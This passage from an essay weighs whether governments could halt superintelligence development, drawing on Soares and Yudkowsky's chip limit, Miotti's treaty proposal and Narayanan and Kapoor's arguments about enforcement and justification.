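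But a government still has to decide what to halt. Soares warned in the CNN report carried by Scripps News that humans would cross the point of no return silently. If he is right, a government can't wait for a signal. In their book, he and Yudkowsky say that nobody knows how much computing power is enough to be fatal, and they suggest a low limit. Nobody could run more than about eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They also want to stop people from publishing research into more efficient AI methods, because such methods could make the limit useless.

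A narrower ban would have to assume more about how superintelligence will arise. Leicht warns in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* that the technical details of the route to dangerous AI keep changing, and that useful policies change with them. For example, a limit on the computing power used to train a model could miss a system that becomes dangerous when it is run with more computing power. A limit on chips would cover both training and running, but it would also affect many researchers and businesses that pose no danger.

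This breadth can block beneficial uses of AI along with dangerous ones. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* criticises Andrea Miotti's proposal for an international treaty to ban superintelligence, arguing that the same AI systems that could design a deadly virus might also produce a vaccine against it. The objection is weaker if less capable systems can also design vaccines, since the treaty would ban only superintelligence. But the treaty's drafters can exempt those systems only if they know roughly what level of capability is dangerous.

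A halt also has to work when people try to evade it. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nuclear controls work as well as they do because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no equivalent bottleneck for AI, and warn that one breakthrough in cheap training could defeat a policy that relies on keeping the technology in few hands. Inspectors would therefore need to know a great deal about how a superintelligence could be built, even if they knew almost nothing about how it could then lead to extinction.

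A halt is also much harder to justify than to describe. Narayanan and Kapoor think that more extraordinary interventions need stronger justification. They call an intervention more extraordinary if it acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who are not responsible for them, or bypasses normal government. A halt would do the first two, though a treaty ratified by national parliaments would avoid the third. Supporters would have to show that the convergence claim is probably true, which depends partly on whether a superintelligence could overcome the obstacles in its way.

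A halt would also do nothing about harms that existing AI systems can cause. Criminals could keep using these systems, and an engineer could still approve a bad change that an AI assistant suggested.

Governments could halt the development of superintelligence because they didn't know how to make it safe. If the halt succeeded, they would eventually face pressure to end it, and they would then need evidence that developers had learned how. They could not judge that evidence without some account of how a superintelligence might go wrong and what would prevent that.
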